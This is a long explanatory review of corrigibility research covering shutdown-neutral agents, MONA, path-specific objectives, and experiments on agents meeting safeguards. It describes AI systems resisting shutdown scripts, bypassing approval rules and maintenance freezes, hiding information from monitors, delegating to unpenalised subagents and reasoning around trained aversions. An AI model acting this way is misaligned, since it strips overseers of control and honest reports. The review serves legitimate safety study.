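Suppose a planner scores 10 if it is shut down early and 80 if it is shut down late. Blocking the shutdown switch lowers both scores by 1 but cuts the chance of early shutdown from 50% to 10%. An ordinary planner compares the expected scores, which are 45 for leaving the switch alone and 72 for blocking it, so it blocks the switch. Thornley's agent compares the plans separately for each shutdown time. Blocking scores 1 less in both cases, so the agent leaves the switch alone. Thornley calls this property neutrality, and it means the agent never gives up value to make one shutdown time more likely than another.

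Having no preference between lengths isn't enough to guarantee neutrality. Thornley and colleagues also assume that the agent won't give anything up to shift the odds between outcomes it doesn't rank. An agent that did would be like someone who chooses to settle a question by tossing a coin and then pays to bias it. They think training would probably remove this self-defeating habit, but they call the argument somewhat speculative. Another assumption is that resisting shutdown always requires the agent to give something up. If the agent could move to a faster computer that was also harder to switch off, it would do better at every length by moving, and neutrality would give it no reason to stay.

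### Training agents to be neutral

To train such agents, Thornley and colleagues have an agent repeat the same task many times and reduce its reward for lengths it has already chosen often. The reward for collecting a coin of value c is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, i is the number of the current attempt, N is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most it could collect at this length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the long one in all of its first ten attempts. On the eleventh, it gets 0.9⁵, or about 0.59 times the usual reward, for another long run, and about 1.69 times the usual reward for a short one. It can't tell one attempt from another, so it can't simply alternate. Its best policy is to choose a length at random and then do as well as possible within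 it.

The first experiments used simple agents in small grids with coins and a button that delayed shutdown, so a run could be short or long. Thornley and colleagues scored how randomly an agent chose between the two lengths, with 1 meaning it chose them equally often. Agents with an ordinary reward scored 0.20 because they nearly always pressed the button to reach a more valuable coin. Agents with the new reward scored 0.99 and learned about as quickly. They collected 90% of the coins available for the length they had chosen, compared with 94% for the ordinary agents.

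*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to larger systems, including two language models with about 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training prompts offered short and long runs, with a good and a bad version of each. Before training, Qwen chose a long run with 99.5% probability. Afterwards it chose the good short run and the good long run almost equally often, even on kinds of task it had not seen in training.

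The researchers then gave the models 500 prompts with the same structure as the table above, in which influencing shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score at each length. The models had trained only on choices whose results were certain. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that training cut Qwen's average probability of influencing shutdown from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. Before training, influencing shutdown was each model's most likely answer to more than half the prompts, and after training it almost never was.

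These results support Thornley's prediction, but a fully neutral model would have given influencing shutdown a probability of 0. In control tests, Qwen was close to indifferent when influencing shutdown carried no score penalty, and favoured it when it improved the score at every length. Both results match the theory and confirm how much the design depends on resistance carrying a penalty. Llama became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved the score at every length. An earlier version of the experiment used prompts in which a smaller Llama model could influence a human overseer, and training reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%.

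The models chose from short menus that stated what the model would give up with each option. This differs greatly from a long task in which an agent has to discover for itself that a shutdown is coming. The researchers plan to test agents that use computers and the web. *ShutdownMod* (2026) could help with this because it offers a way to turn any agent trajectory into a test of how the agent responds to shutdown.

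Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up too much. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run or 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent collects 100. A neutral agent chooses between the runs at random and collects 50.5 on average, and its loss grows without limit as the long run becomes more valuable. The experiments' measure of usefulness misses this loss because it compares each run only with others of the same length. Thorstad compares the agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he'll be better off not paying, whether or not he goes to jail.

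*Towards Shutdownable Agents* acknowledges that its measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful in that sense, but the paper leaves an experimental test to future work. The loss may matter less in practice because people can decide how long an agent runs. It matters more if a task requires an agent to keep itself running, for example by recharging its battery before a long delivery.

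Neutrality might also be as hard to train reliably as good values. Thornley expects it to be easier, since it is a simple property and developers can easily see how long an agent ran. The experiments with small models are encouraging, but they can't show whether the same holds for a stronger planner.

### Giving no credit for influence over a protected variable

Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt propose a more general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). Developers draw a diagram of how an agent's actions affect its score and mark the part of the world they don't want it to manipulate, called the "delicate state". The agent gets credit only for effects that reach its score by other routes. It calculates a plan's value as if the delicate state behaved as it would have under a standard default action.

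The aim is to remove the planner's instrumental control incentive. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains this incentive with a hypothetical test in which an agent can choose its effect on one variable separately from all its other effects. If that choice would matter to its score, the agent has an incentive to control the variable.

In the approval example, leaving an awkward detail out of the request cost the agent 2 points but made approval likelier, so the dishonest request was worth more than the honest one. If the developers protect the manager's decision, the agent calculates both values with the chance of approval fixed at 0.55:

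V(honest request) = 0.55 × 100 = 55

V(detail left out) = 0.55 × 100 − 2 = 53

The agent sends the honest request, but it has no reason to avoid misleading the manager either. If leaving out the detail saved 2 points of effort, the shorter request would be worth 57, and the agent would send it even though it misled her. It also wouldn't spend 1 point explaining its plan clearly, since it gets no credit for helping her decide. Like utility indifference, the method removes a reason to interfere with a safeguard without giving the agent a reason to make it work.

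Developers also need to know which variables to protect and how the agent's actions affect them. If they protect the manager's decision but forget that her deputy can approve requests too, the agent still has a reason to mislead the deputy. And developers have to choose the default action carefully, since "what would have happened otherwise" depends on it.

### Monitoring and permissions

Utility indifference can also be applied to monitoring. If the agent receives compensation whenever a monitor causes someone to halt it, the likelihood of a halt no longer affects its choices. It then has no reason to hide anything, but the prospect of being caught also no longer deters it. In the approval example, compensation would raise the value of using the old password from 83.5 to 93. Developers would then need a penalty of more than 38 for skipping the approval, instead of 28.5, to make the agent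 wait.

Permissions cause a different problem, because the agent keeps running after a refusal. If it receives 100 points in compensation when the manager says no, it has no reason to prevent the refusal, but it can still use the password afterwards and earn another 83.5. The shutdown design avoids this because pressing the button changes the agent's score, which from then on rewards shutting down. For a permission, developers would have to specify a score that rewards the agent for continuing without the forbidden step, which amounts to a penalty or a prohibition.

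The off-switch game fits permissions better, because proposing an action and waiting for an answer is already an approval step. A robot that is unsure what people want would also prefer to have a competent monitor, which might catch its mistakes. But many permissions are crude automatic rules. If a filter blocks every email sent after six o'clock, the block is little evidence of whether this particular email is harmful, and a helpful robot might treat it as an ordinary obstacle and find another way to send the message. The robot might hesitate if it took the rule itself as evidence of what people want, but that reason would again weaken as it became more confident about what they want.

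Thornley's design covers monitoring only when the monitor leads to shutdown. A reply in the discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* points out that a neutral agent won't accept a loss to conceal something merely to avoid an early shutdown. But if the monitor leads people to take away one of the agent's tools, the agent may run for just as long and do worse, so it has a reason to hide. A manager's refusal to give permission has the same effect. Developers could try to train an agent to have no preference between trajectories in which the manager approves and those in which she refuses. They would then need to reward it according to whether she had made a genuine decision, which is much harder to observe than how long the agent ran.

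Path-specific objectives can in principle protect any variable, including a monitor's alerts or a manager's decision. Protecting the manager's decision stops the agent from gaining by influencing it, but using the password doesn't influence it. The agent ignores the decision, and using the password is still worth 83.5, compared with 55 for waiting. If developers also protect the monitor's alerts, with waiting as the default action, the agent values using the password as if it would set off no more alerts than waiting does. This raises the value of using the password to 93.

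## Does an exemption last as the system learns, reflects and delegates?

The designs described so far assume that an exemption stays as the developers made it. But a capable system picks up new ways of reasoning and hands work to other systems. Its developers train it further, and it may become able to examine and modify itself. Each of these could undo an exemption that worked at first.

### When the system describes the obstacle differently

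Soares wrote *Deep Deceptiveness* in response to researchers at large AI companies who seemed to think that developers could simply train a system not to deceive. In his story about the biology laboratory, the AI can't think about the operators' review because training has given it mechanisms that cut off the first signs of a deceptive thought. In line with the work on safe interruptibility, it also doesn't remember operators rejecting its instructions. It sees that delays grow with the length of its instructions, and estimates from this a chance of more than 1% that its next batch will lock up the laboratory for 200 years. It was trained to avoid accidents on that scale, so it investigates.

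The AI starts to work out which instructions cause delays, but the mechanisms that block deceptive thoughts keep interrupting it. The part that monitors its reasoning detects only that a useful line of thought has stalled, and tries a method that has worked elsewhere. It translates the problem into an abstract graph, the format it uses for strategy games and network routing. The graph has a point for each operator and a number for how carefully that operator tends to check. A brute-force search then finds a solution, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send the long request after a dozen or so much smaller ones. The blocking mechanisms don't fire during this search because they never learned to recognise deception in a graph. Extending them to graphs might damage the AI's ability to play strategy games.

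The same thing could happen to any exemption that depends on recognising a safeguard. Suppose developers train the sales-report agent never to think about skipping the manager's approval. It can still record that one step takes three days and look for an order of steps with less waiting. If requests in a colleague's queue go through automatically, the agent may start using that queue and regard it as better scheduling.

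Soares's explanation is that deception would serve the AI's goals, and a system good at discovering useful facts has many ways to discover this one. Training it to shy away from particular thoughts would do little harm to its abilities, but training it to shy away from combining familiar methods in new ways would be "crippling", because general reasoning consists largely of such combinations. He therefore thinks success with a young system is weak evidence of how a mature one will behave. He compares this to people who would refuse to stab a hundred civilians standing in a line but might drop a bomb that kills tens of thousands, because their aversion doesn't extend to the more abstract plan.

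Soares's remedy of making deception useless to the system resembles what utility indifference and Thornley's neutral agents attempt for shutdown. His other remedy is to keep the system's thoughts from ever combining in a way that reveals the advantage of deception. Developers would probably have to list the subjects the system may think about, have it flag any new combination of methods that makes success look much more likely, and employ many people to review the flags.

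Mark Xu, a researcher who read a draft, asked why the nearest strategy for escaping the block would be a search through a graph rather than something far more mundane. Soares agreed that the question was fair. A mundane strategy would be easier for developers to foresee, but also easier for the system to find. Another commenter suggested a classifier that judges the system's plans about how to think as well as its plans for the laboratory. The system would then be averse to looking for ways round its own aversion, though it might still stumble on one. That is an improvement, but the AI in the story was trying to find out why its thoughts kept stopping, not looking for a way round its aversion.

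Byrnes, who proposed scoring plans for human control as well as results, thought the story was bound to end badly because the AI applied all its intelligence to the biology and none to being honest. If it had wanted just as strongly to be honest, it would have searched for ways its plans might mislead the operators, and counted each one it found and fixed as an achievement. Such a system would ask what was special about a particular weekday if a plan depended on it. Byrnes's reply shows that Soares's conclusion depends on how the exemption works. The conclusion applies much more to a system that merely fails to think about evasion than to one that watches for it. But Byrnes admits that how to train a system to watch for evasion is an open question, and both he and Soares offer only thought experiments.

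### How reward for finished tasks can wear an exemption down

Further training can weaken an exemption even if the system never thinks about it. Suppose developers run the approval task many times, keep the runs in which the report goes out on time, and train the agent to imitate them. At first the agent uses the old password in only 1% of runs. Runs in which it waits for the manager succeed 55% of the time, and runs in which it uses the password succeed 85.5% of the time (0.90 × 0.95). Out of 10,000 runs, the developers keep about 5,445 in which the agent waited and about 86 in which it used the password. Password use therefore rises from 1% of all runs to about 1.5% of the runs the agent is trained to imitate.

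If the agent copies these proportions exactly, the odds that it uses the password grow by a factor of 0.855/0.55, or about 1.55, in every round:

| Rounds of training | Share of runs that use the password |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 5 | 8% |
| 10 | 45% |
| 15 | 88% |

This example simplifies real training, but it shows why the exemption weakens. The developers reward finished reports, the password helps the agent finish them, and nobody checks how each report got out. If the agent had never used the password, training could not have reinforced its use.

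The developers can reverse the trend by discarding successful runs in which they notice the password. In this example, they need to catch more than about 36% of the successful runs that use it. But suppose the agent sometimes uses a second detour that works equally well but that reviewers never notice. Discarding the password runs then eliminates use of the password, but the other detour spreads as fast as before, so the training selects for detours that reviewers miss.

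Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) describe a similar danger in *MONA*. An agent trained to make money using a computer discovers that it can email ransomware, and a scanner catches the malicious code. If the developers then train the agent against the scanner, it might learn to compress the code to avoid detection rather than stop sending ransomware.

### Training on foresight instead of results

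Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose a method called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA). In ordinary reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, training favours the action with the highest total of

reward now + expected later rewards

MONA replaces the second term with a judgement by an overseer, who may be a person or another model:

reward now + overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be

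Suppose the agent quietly gives itself the manager's access rights on Monday and uses them to send the report on Thursday. Ordinary training would reward Monday's action for Thursday's success. MONA would reward it only according to the overseer's judgment on Monday, so an overseer who saw no good reason for the action would give it little reward, even without realizing it was the first step of a scheme. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer.

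Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three small settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then code, and it earned reward when the code passed those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then poor code that passed them. The MONA model earned less reward, but its code did better on good tests that neither model had seen.

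In the second setting, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the application using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model hardly ever triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than is possible without using nationality. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but described the same finances with more doubt when the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English". The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference to its results.

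In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality. It still didn't mention nationality, and still conveyed it through tone. The researchers suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. If so, that reluctance survived, but training taught the model to defeat its purpose by conveying nationality indirectly. Developers who checked only for explicit mentions would have concluded that the model's scruple was intact.

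The third setting was a simple grid where an agent had to push a box into a hole. A camera monitored the hole and ended the run when it detected a box going in. An agent with long-term rewards learned to block the camera with one box so it could push in both and score twice. The MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped. When the researchers made the overseer's estimates much less accurate, they could still get good behaviour by letting the agent optimise a few steps ahead.

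MONA fails if the overseer's estimate depends on what happens next. In the loan setting, the researchers tried rating each summary by letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision and checking whether it was right. The model being trained soon learned to signal nationality to the copy. MONA also doesn't help with a detour that takes only one step. If using the old password is a single action and the overseer mistakes it for a normal login, MONA rewards it as ordinary training would. The agent also has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its current action, whether or not the action deserves it. And because MONA only removes a reward for scheming, a system that has already acquired a tendency to scheme from elsewhere may keep it.

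However, a system trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that its overseers can't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues cite Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol and which top players first took for a blunder. Training with MONA would probably never have produced it. They don't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, for which they preferred better monitoring, and present it as preparation for systems whose strategies people can't follow. For safeguards, the trade-off may be worthwhile sooner, because a company loses little if its agent never discovers a brilliant way to get reports approved.

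### Would a planner remove its own exemption?

A system that can examine and change itself might remove its exemption deliberately. An exemption that the system would keep in that position is reflectively stable. Suppose the agent could edit its own score and delete the 40-point penalty for skipping approvals. It judges this plan, like any other, by the score it has now. After the edit it would use the password, and its present score counts that as a detour:

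V(delete the penalty, then use the password) = 83.5 − 40 = 43.5

The agent leaves the penalty alone and waits because doing so is worth 55. A planner keeps an exemption that is part of its goal for the same reason it resists a change of goal.

A filter that developers add to a planner from outside has no such protection. The filter isn't part of the planner's score, but it lowers the value of the best available plan from 83.5 to 55, so disabling it is worth up to 28.5 points. This makes the filter an obstacle, just as the broken server was. It will last only if it also blocks every plan for disabling it. Soares's story ends with this problem. After solving the graph, the AI translates the solution back into ordinary terms and finds that it had all the necessary knowledge from the start. It concludes that its thoughts on certain subjects don't run properly, and starts repairing the fault.

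An agent may have reason to delete a penalty even when the penalty is part of its score. Suppose the score subtracts 40 only when the agent's current action is a detour, so that later detours don't lower it. Deleting the penalty doesn't skip an approval, so the plan to delete it and then use the password scores the full 83.5. The person in Carlsmith's example, who won't lie now even to prevent five later lies, follows a rule of this kind. To last, such a rule must also forbid actions that weaken it.

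It is hard to predict whether a trained aversion will end up inside a system's goals or outside them. Byrnes points out that nearly everyone enjoys ice cream, yet some people wholeheartedly endorse the desire and others see it as an urge to fight. A commenter debating him expected aversions to deception to end up outside, because "don't deceive" rules out a huge and irregular range of behaviour, unlike a definite target such as "invent nanotechnology". Developers would have to punish whatever their crude detectors caught, which would teach the system to flinch at certain thoughts. The commenter doubted that many of these flinches would survive once the system began to reflect on their purpose.

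Byrnes didn't see why one aim should have a built-in advantage, since each makes the other harder to achieve. But he thought punishment might work less well than reward in training. A system that finds deception unpleasant may avoid asking whether its plan is deceptive, because the question is unpleasant too. Rewarding it for acting honestly might work better. If so, it would be better to train an agent to take satisfaction in a properly approved report than to dread the password.

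The argument from present goals covers only changes that the planner chooses, but training and the system's own learning can change its goals without any such choice. In a debate with Rohin Shah, another researcher imagined a system that always does what its supervisor wants and tends to adopt her attitudes to other people. It learns how much she loves her best friend and gradually comes to care about him. Then it wonders what it would do if she ever tried to hurt him, and decides that it will always help her except in that case. It now has an exception to accepting her control, although it never planned to weaken that control. Wanting to keep its goals doesn't help the system much here, because it can't know how a thought will change them until it has had the thought.

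Shah answered that this is a problem for every goal and gives no special reason to worry about corrigibility. A system built to make money could also drift away from making money. That is true, but its developers can repair that drift if the system still accepts correction. They may not get the chance if a system drifts away from accepting correction.

Stability is also unwelcome when the exemption is wrong. Suppose the agent is penalized for skipping approvals but not for sending misleading requests. It can still send a request that omits the awkward detail, which is worth 78. When the developers notice this and try to extend the penalty, the agent predicts that it will have to send honest requests, which are worth 55. The correction would lose it 23 points under its current scoring, so it has a reason to resist. Byrnes remarked half-jokingly that a system trained to accept corrections to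 its desires might accept them only if its training had gone perfectly and it needed none. He thought this was partly true but too simple, since a system could also want its developers to finish correcting its desires.

### Subagents and successors

An agent can also hand its work to another agent that has no exemption. If the sales-report agent's penalty counts only its own detours, it can start a subagent without the penalty, let the subagent use the password, and collect the full 83.5. In a footnote to *Deep Deceptiveness*, Soares describes an AI that decides it isn't clever enough for a task and writes another AI to do it. Leaving the mechanisms that block deceptive thoughts out of the new AI isn't a deceptive act, so the first AI's mechanisms may not prevent it. He sees this as the extreme case of what happens when a single system combines its methods in a new way.

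Soares, Yudkowsky and their co-authors therefore required in 2015 that a system which accepts shutdown should create other agents only if they accept it too. *Simplifying Corrigibility* (2024) proposes dropping this requirement from the definition of corrigibility. According to the essay, the hard part is that the system must not resist being shut down or changed, because no ranking of end states straightforwardly captures this. Creating an agent that resists shutdown would be a disaster, as would steering an asteroid into the Earth, and developers could prevent both by making the score favour outcomes that change little and that people can reverse. Researchers could then work on preventing such disasters separately from the problem of keeping the system from resisting shutdown or change.

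The division is helpful if it holds, though the essay concedes that nobody has a suitable score yet. A commenter asked how anyone could tell from the state of the universe in a hundred years whether an AI had manipulated him in 2032. The essay's defence was that the developers would need the score only until they had used the corrigible system to build a fully aligned one.

The comparison with an asteroid fits a superintelligent successor better than an everyday subagent. A subagent that uses an old password to send one report changes very little, and the company can change the password afterwards, so the detour would hardly affect a score that penalises large and irreversible effects. A more direct solution for such cases is to count a detour by any agent the system starts as the system's own. The system would then have a reason to pass its exemption on, but developers would still have to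 decide how far its responsibility extends. It clearly covers a subagent that the system starts deliberately, but it is harder to say whether it covers a colleague's agent that reads the system's notes and copies its methods.

### Does rough corrigibility improve itself?

Paul Christiano is more optimistic. His essay *Corrigibility* (2017), which shares its title with the 2015 paper, begins with an agent that acts on what its overseer wants in the short term, which includes keeping the agent under her control. When she presses the off switch, the agent stops because she wants it to at that moment, without any need for compensation or balanced incentives. The agent also has no general reason to protect its goals from change, since she has preferences about that too.

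An ordinary agent tends to build successors that share its own goals. If those goals slightly distort what people want, its successors inherit the distortion and may add to it. Christiano argues that a corrigible agent would instead build successors that share its overseer's preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only roughly, it can tell that she would want the next system to understand them better. Many different starting points would therefore lead to the same place, and he calls this range of starting points a "broad basin of attraction". He compares such systems to walkers at the bottom of a ravine, where a stumble does little harm, rather than on a balance beam.

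If this is right, it solves the problem of the badly specified penalty, because an agent that wants its overseer to be able to correct it would report that the penalty doesn't cover misleading requests. But Christiano warns that an agent which accepts correction only because it shares its overseer's long-term values could become her adversary if their values differed even slightly.

Yudkowsky has objected that a system might seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than people, then behave in extreme ways once it is smarter and reconsiders the same principle. Christiano replies that he expects corrigibility to shape how the system reasons, rather than to be a principle that it looks up and reconsiders. He also thinks that predicting a person would object to being misled is fairly easy, and much easier than inventing a good deception, so a smarter system should get this right more often.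 He grants that corrigibility learned in training can fail in unfamiliar situations, like anything else learned in training, and that it doesn't protect against such failures.

The researcher who told the story of the best friend doubts that the basin exists. Nobody can measure corrigibility in a way that would let training correct every slip. The system has to monitor itself, and a change might weaken the monitoring, the wish to be corrigible, or its idea of what corrigibility is. The system seems unlikely to notice and correct all of the millions of ways it could drift. Shah thought a single reason could cover them all, just as one proof shows that 1 + 1 isn't 3, 4 or any other wrong number. A system that wants to remain corrigible and understands what it is doing will reject any change it recognizes as making it less corrigible. This argument is convincing for changes the system can foresee,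 but the story was about a change it couldn't foresee.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, agrees with much of Christiano's picture but doesn't expect corrigibility to emerge on its own. His *0. CAST* (2024) proposes training a system to want only corrigibility, and argues that training it as one desirable property among many is probably a bad idea. Any other goal gives the system a reason to resist corrections that conflict with it. In the approval example, an agent with Harms's single goal would care about the report only because the manager asked for it. Bypassing her would defeat the purpose of sending it, so the design wouldn't need a penalty that outweighs the 100 points. But if a company later trained such an agent by rewarding it for finished reports, it could accidentally give the agent a second goal.

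*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) applies the proposal to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current AI systems. The model's overriding objective would be to empower particular people to guide, correct and control it. In an interview Wilbin recorded in October 2025, Harms said that essentially no empirical work had followed.

Harms has also found serious flaws in his own proposal, a formula for a person's power over the world that the system would try to maximise. The formula subtracted a baseline, so the system could raise its score by making the baseline cases terrible, and those were the cases in which people act on their real values, as they normally do. A system that followed the formula would have become incorrigible and ruined as much of the universe as it could. None of the researchers who had read the proposal noticed this, and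 Harms now recommends discarding the formula.

Harms still thinks a single goal of corrigibility is the most promising approach, but he has become more doubtful about the basin. A system may behave almost corrigibly but still be far from a fully corrigible design. If getting there requires a different architecture, small corrections won't be enough, and a large change might lose the corrigibility the system already had. He also expects developers to run out of useful warning signs early. A mechanic who stops an engine from making a strange noise can drive the car to check whether the fault is gone, but running a very powerful AI to check whether it is safe could be catastrophic. Harms expects that without a much better theory of how such minds work, developers will end up with systems that look safer and safer without being safe.

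## What do controlled experiments on AI agents show?

Nobody can directly observe a language-model agent's score, or be sure that it has one, so researchers give an agent a task, put a safeguard in its way and record what happens. If the agent gets round the safeguard, it may have worked out that doing so would help it finish the task, as the argument about planners predicts. But its instructions may also have left unclear whether the task or the safeguard took priority, or training may have given it a habit of pressing on past obstacles. It may also have noticed that it was being tested and done what it thought the test called for. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 partly distinguish between these explanations.

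### When the approved route is blocked

In *Instrumental Choices* (2026), Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko tested ten models on seven tasks that a remote office assistant might get. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. In one task, the agent could cover a budget shortfall by taking credits from another team. In others, it could override a maintenance freeze or disable a scheduled shutdown. The prompt never suggested the shortcut, but the agent could find it among its files and tools. Each model attempted eight versions of every task, three times each, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program then checked the state of the system, so the results didn't depend on the agent's account of its actions.

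Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Each version had 210 runs. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues give the counts for the first and last rows below, and the other counts follow from the differences and total they report.

| Version | Shortcut | Official route | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Forbidden | Open | 4 |
| Agent under observation | Forbidden | Open | 6 |
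| Vague rules | Unclear | Open | 14 |
| Critical task | Forbidden | Open | 4 |
| Critical task with existential framing | Forbidden | Open | 3 |
| Permitted shortcut | Permitted | Open | 17 |
| Permitted but useless shortcut | Permitted | Open | 1 |
| Blocked official route | Forbidden | Blocked | 37 |

The overall rate includes 18 cases, out of 86, in which the rules allowed the shortcut, so the agent wasn't bypassing any rule. When the rules clearly forbade it and the official route worked, agents took the shortcut in only 17 of 840 runs, or 2%.

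Blocking the official route had the largest effect. An agent that kept to the rules then had to leave the task unfinished, like the sales-report agent after its manager has refused. The number of runs in which the agent took a shortcut rose from 4 to 37, but in the other 173 blocked runs it did not take one. A planner that knew of the shortcut and cared only about finishing would have taken it every time, so at least one premise of the argument was false in most blocked runs. The agent may have given weight to the rule, or it may not have found a shortcut that worked, and it is unclear from the counts which explanation is right.

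In two runs of the budget task, the agents clearly had the same option. Each scaled down its own team's services but was still 500 credits short, and applied for an extension that would come too late. The rules required the finance department's approval for transfers between teams. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and stopped. GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, moved 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later.

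The best evidence that agents took the shortcut because it was useful comes from the versions that permitted it. When the shortcut no longer helped with the task, its use fell from 17 runs to 1, a drop of 7.6 percentage points. Agents acting out of habit or confusion would probably have kept using it. The numbers are small, though, and this comparison covers only permitted shortcuts.

Describing the task as critical made no difference. Agents completed the task in 98.9% of runs in which the official route was open, so the shortcut offered them almost nothing, however high the stakes. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the idea that agents weigh a fixed penalty for breaking a rule against the value of the task, in which case they should break the rule more often as the stakes rise. A better test would raise the stakes while the official route is blocked, and none of the eight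 versions does both.

Observation didn't reduce shortcuts either. Observed agents took 6 shortcuts, while baseline agents took 4. If agents had followed the rules mainly for fear of getting caught, the observed ones should have taken fewer. With so few cases, however, the experiment could easily have missed a modest deterrent effect.

### Which agents took shortcuts, and what stopped them

Two Google models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accounted for 57 of the 86 cases and took the shortcut in about 17% of their runs. The other eight models together took it in 2.2% of theirs, and two of them, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, never did. All ten models can operate a computer and follow a procedure of several steps, so the difference probably has more to do with propensity than capability. The difference also makes it hard to argue that skill at ordinary tasks brings a fixed readiness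 to break rules.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues then had three AI models review the records of all 86 cases. The review confirmed that the agent had taken a shortcut to complete its task in 83. In 74 of these, the agent had tried the official route first. In 69, it had opened the relevant policy, or another document that stated the limit, before it acted. In 78, it had connected the shortcut to its task in its ordinary messages. This is the habit of getting round obstacles that Soares described. Ignorance of the rules explains few of the cases, although opening a document doesn't prove that the agent understood it.

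The two Gemini models also took part in a smaller follow-up on the three tasks that had produced the most shortcuts. With the official route blocked, they took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder to report problems instead of breaking the rules cut this to 4 of 18. Stating the specific limit in the prompt had the same effect, and so did adding a tool for reporting that the official route was blocked. Making that report counted as completing the task. With the reminder, Gemini Pro's shortcuts fell from 7 in 9 runs to none, while Gemini Flash's fell only from 6 to 4.

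Unlike the two reminders, the reporting tool lets the agent finish its job by reporting the blockage, so it no longer needs the shortcut. Fourteen of the 18 runs ended with such a report. In one run, however, Gemini Pro overrode the maintenance freeze, completed the deployment and only then reported that it had been blocked. In some runs with reminders, Gemini Flash switched the override on, finished the work and switched it off again. Byrnes's planner, which scores whether people remain in control, was meant to rule out this kind of temporary takeover.

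Carlsmith's critics worry that a planner will search for strategies its rules don't cover, and one run with the limit stated in the prompt resembles this. Gemini Pro made a forbidden transfer between teams, then reversed it to comply. It then decided that the other team's account was an internal resource of the platform and made the transfer again. The rule still applied, but the agent had found a way to describe the transfer that the rule didn't seem to cover.

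Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues recorded what the agents did without inferring a motive from it. They found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users, and they warn that their seven short tasks with simulated services simplify real work.

### Can a clear instruction remove resistance to shutdown?

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran a series of shutdown tests in 2025. Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues asked thirteen models to work through a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that requesting the next problem would trigger a script to shut it down. The model could allow the shutdown, or interfere with the script and keep working. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

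In the experiments covered by Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, the models had a task that shutdown would have interrupted, and nobody had told them that shutdown mattered more. The obstacle claim doesn't require the "survival drive" that the article raised as a possibility.

Schlatter and his colleagues also tried telling the models to allow the shutdown. By Thorstad's account, an instruction in the user's message cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the message added that the model should comply even if this interfered with its task. It fell to 2% only when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction". *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that some models resisted in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction to allow shutdown. The placement of the instruction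 may explain the higher figure, because resistance was higher when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put a model's standing instructions.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that unclear instructions explain much of the resistance to shutdown. As Thorstad describes their experiment, they clarified the instructions by telling three leading models that accepting shutdown meant going on to request the next task. Resistance fell to zero. It stayed there even when they told the models they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, when a survival drive should have been strongest.

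A participant in BlueDot's one-week project sprint checked both results on o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. With Palisade's wording, which already included a request to allow shutdown, the model resisted shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs. Palisade had reported 23.4%. With wording like DeepMind's, the model didn't resist in any of 100 runs, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

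These results make a survival drive an unlikely explanation of Palisade's findings, but they are compatible with instrumental reasoning. Unclear instructions explain why the model had to choose between finishing the problems and letting itself be shut down, but not why it so often chose to finish. A model has treated a shutdown script as an obstacle if it disables the script so that it can finish the problems, when nobody has clearly told it which matters more. The reply does show that one clear sentence could serve as an exemption for these models in this setting, which counts against the view that exemptions are hard to build. This result is less informative about whether exemptions last, and a developer can write such a sentence only for a safeguard she expects to conflict with the task.

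Thorstad adds that this was one study of one artificial task, that nothing harmful depended on the outcome, and that the resistance came largely from Grok 4. His point about harm matters for arguments about catastrophe, but not for the claim that a planner treats its safeguards as ordinary obstacles. His point about Grok 4 is right when the models are told to allow shutdown. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4 did.

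### Stop requests in the middle of real work

*ShutdownMod* provides a larger and more recent test. The researchers took recordings of agents at work, cut each one off, inserted a request to stop and let a model respond. The recordings came from two standard sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of sessions between real software developers and AI agents. Seven models received 63,000 requests in six wordings. The models could check a digital signature to see whether a request came from the operator.

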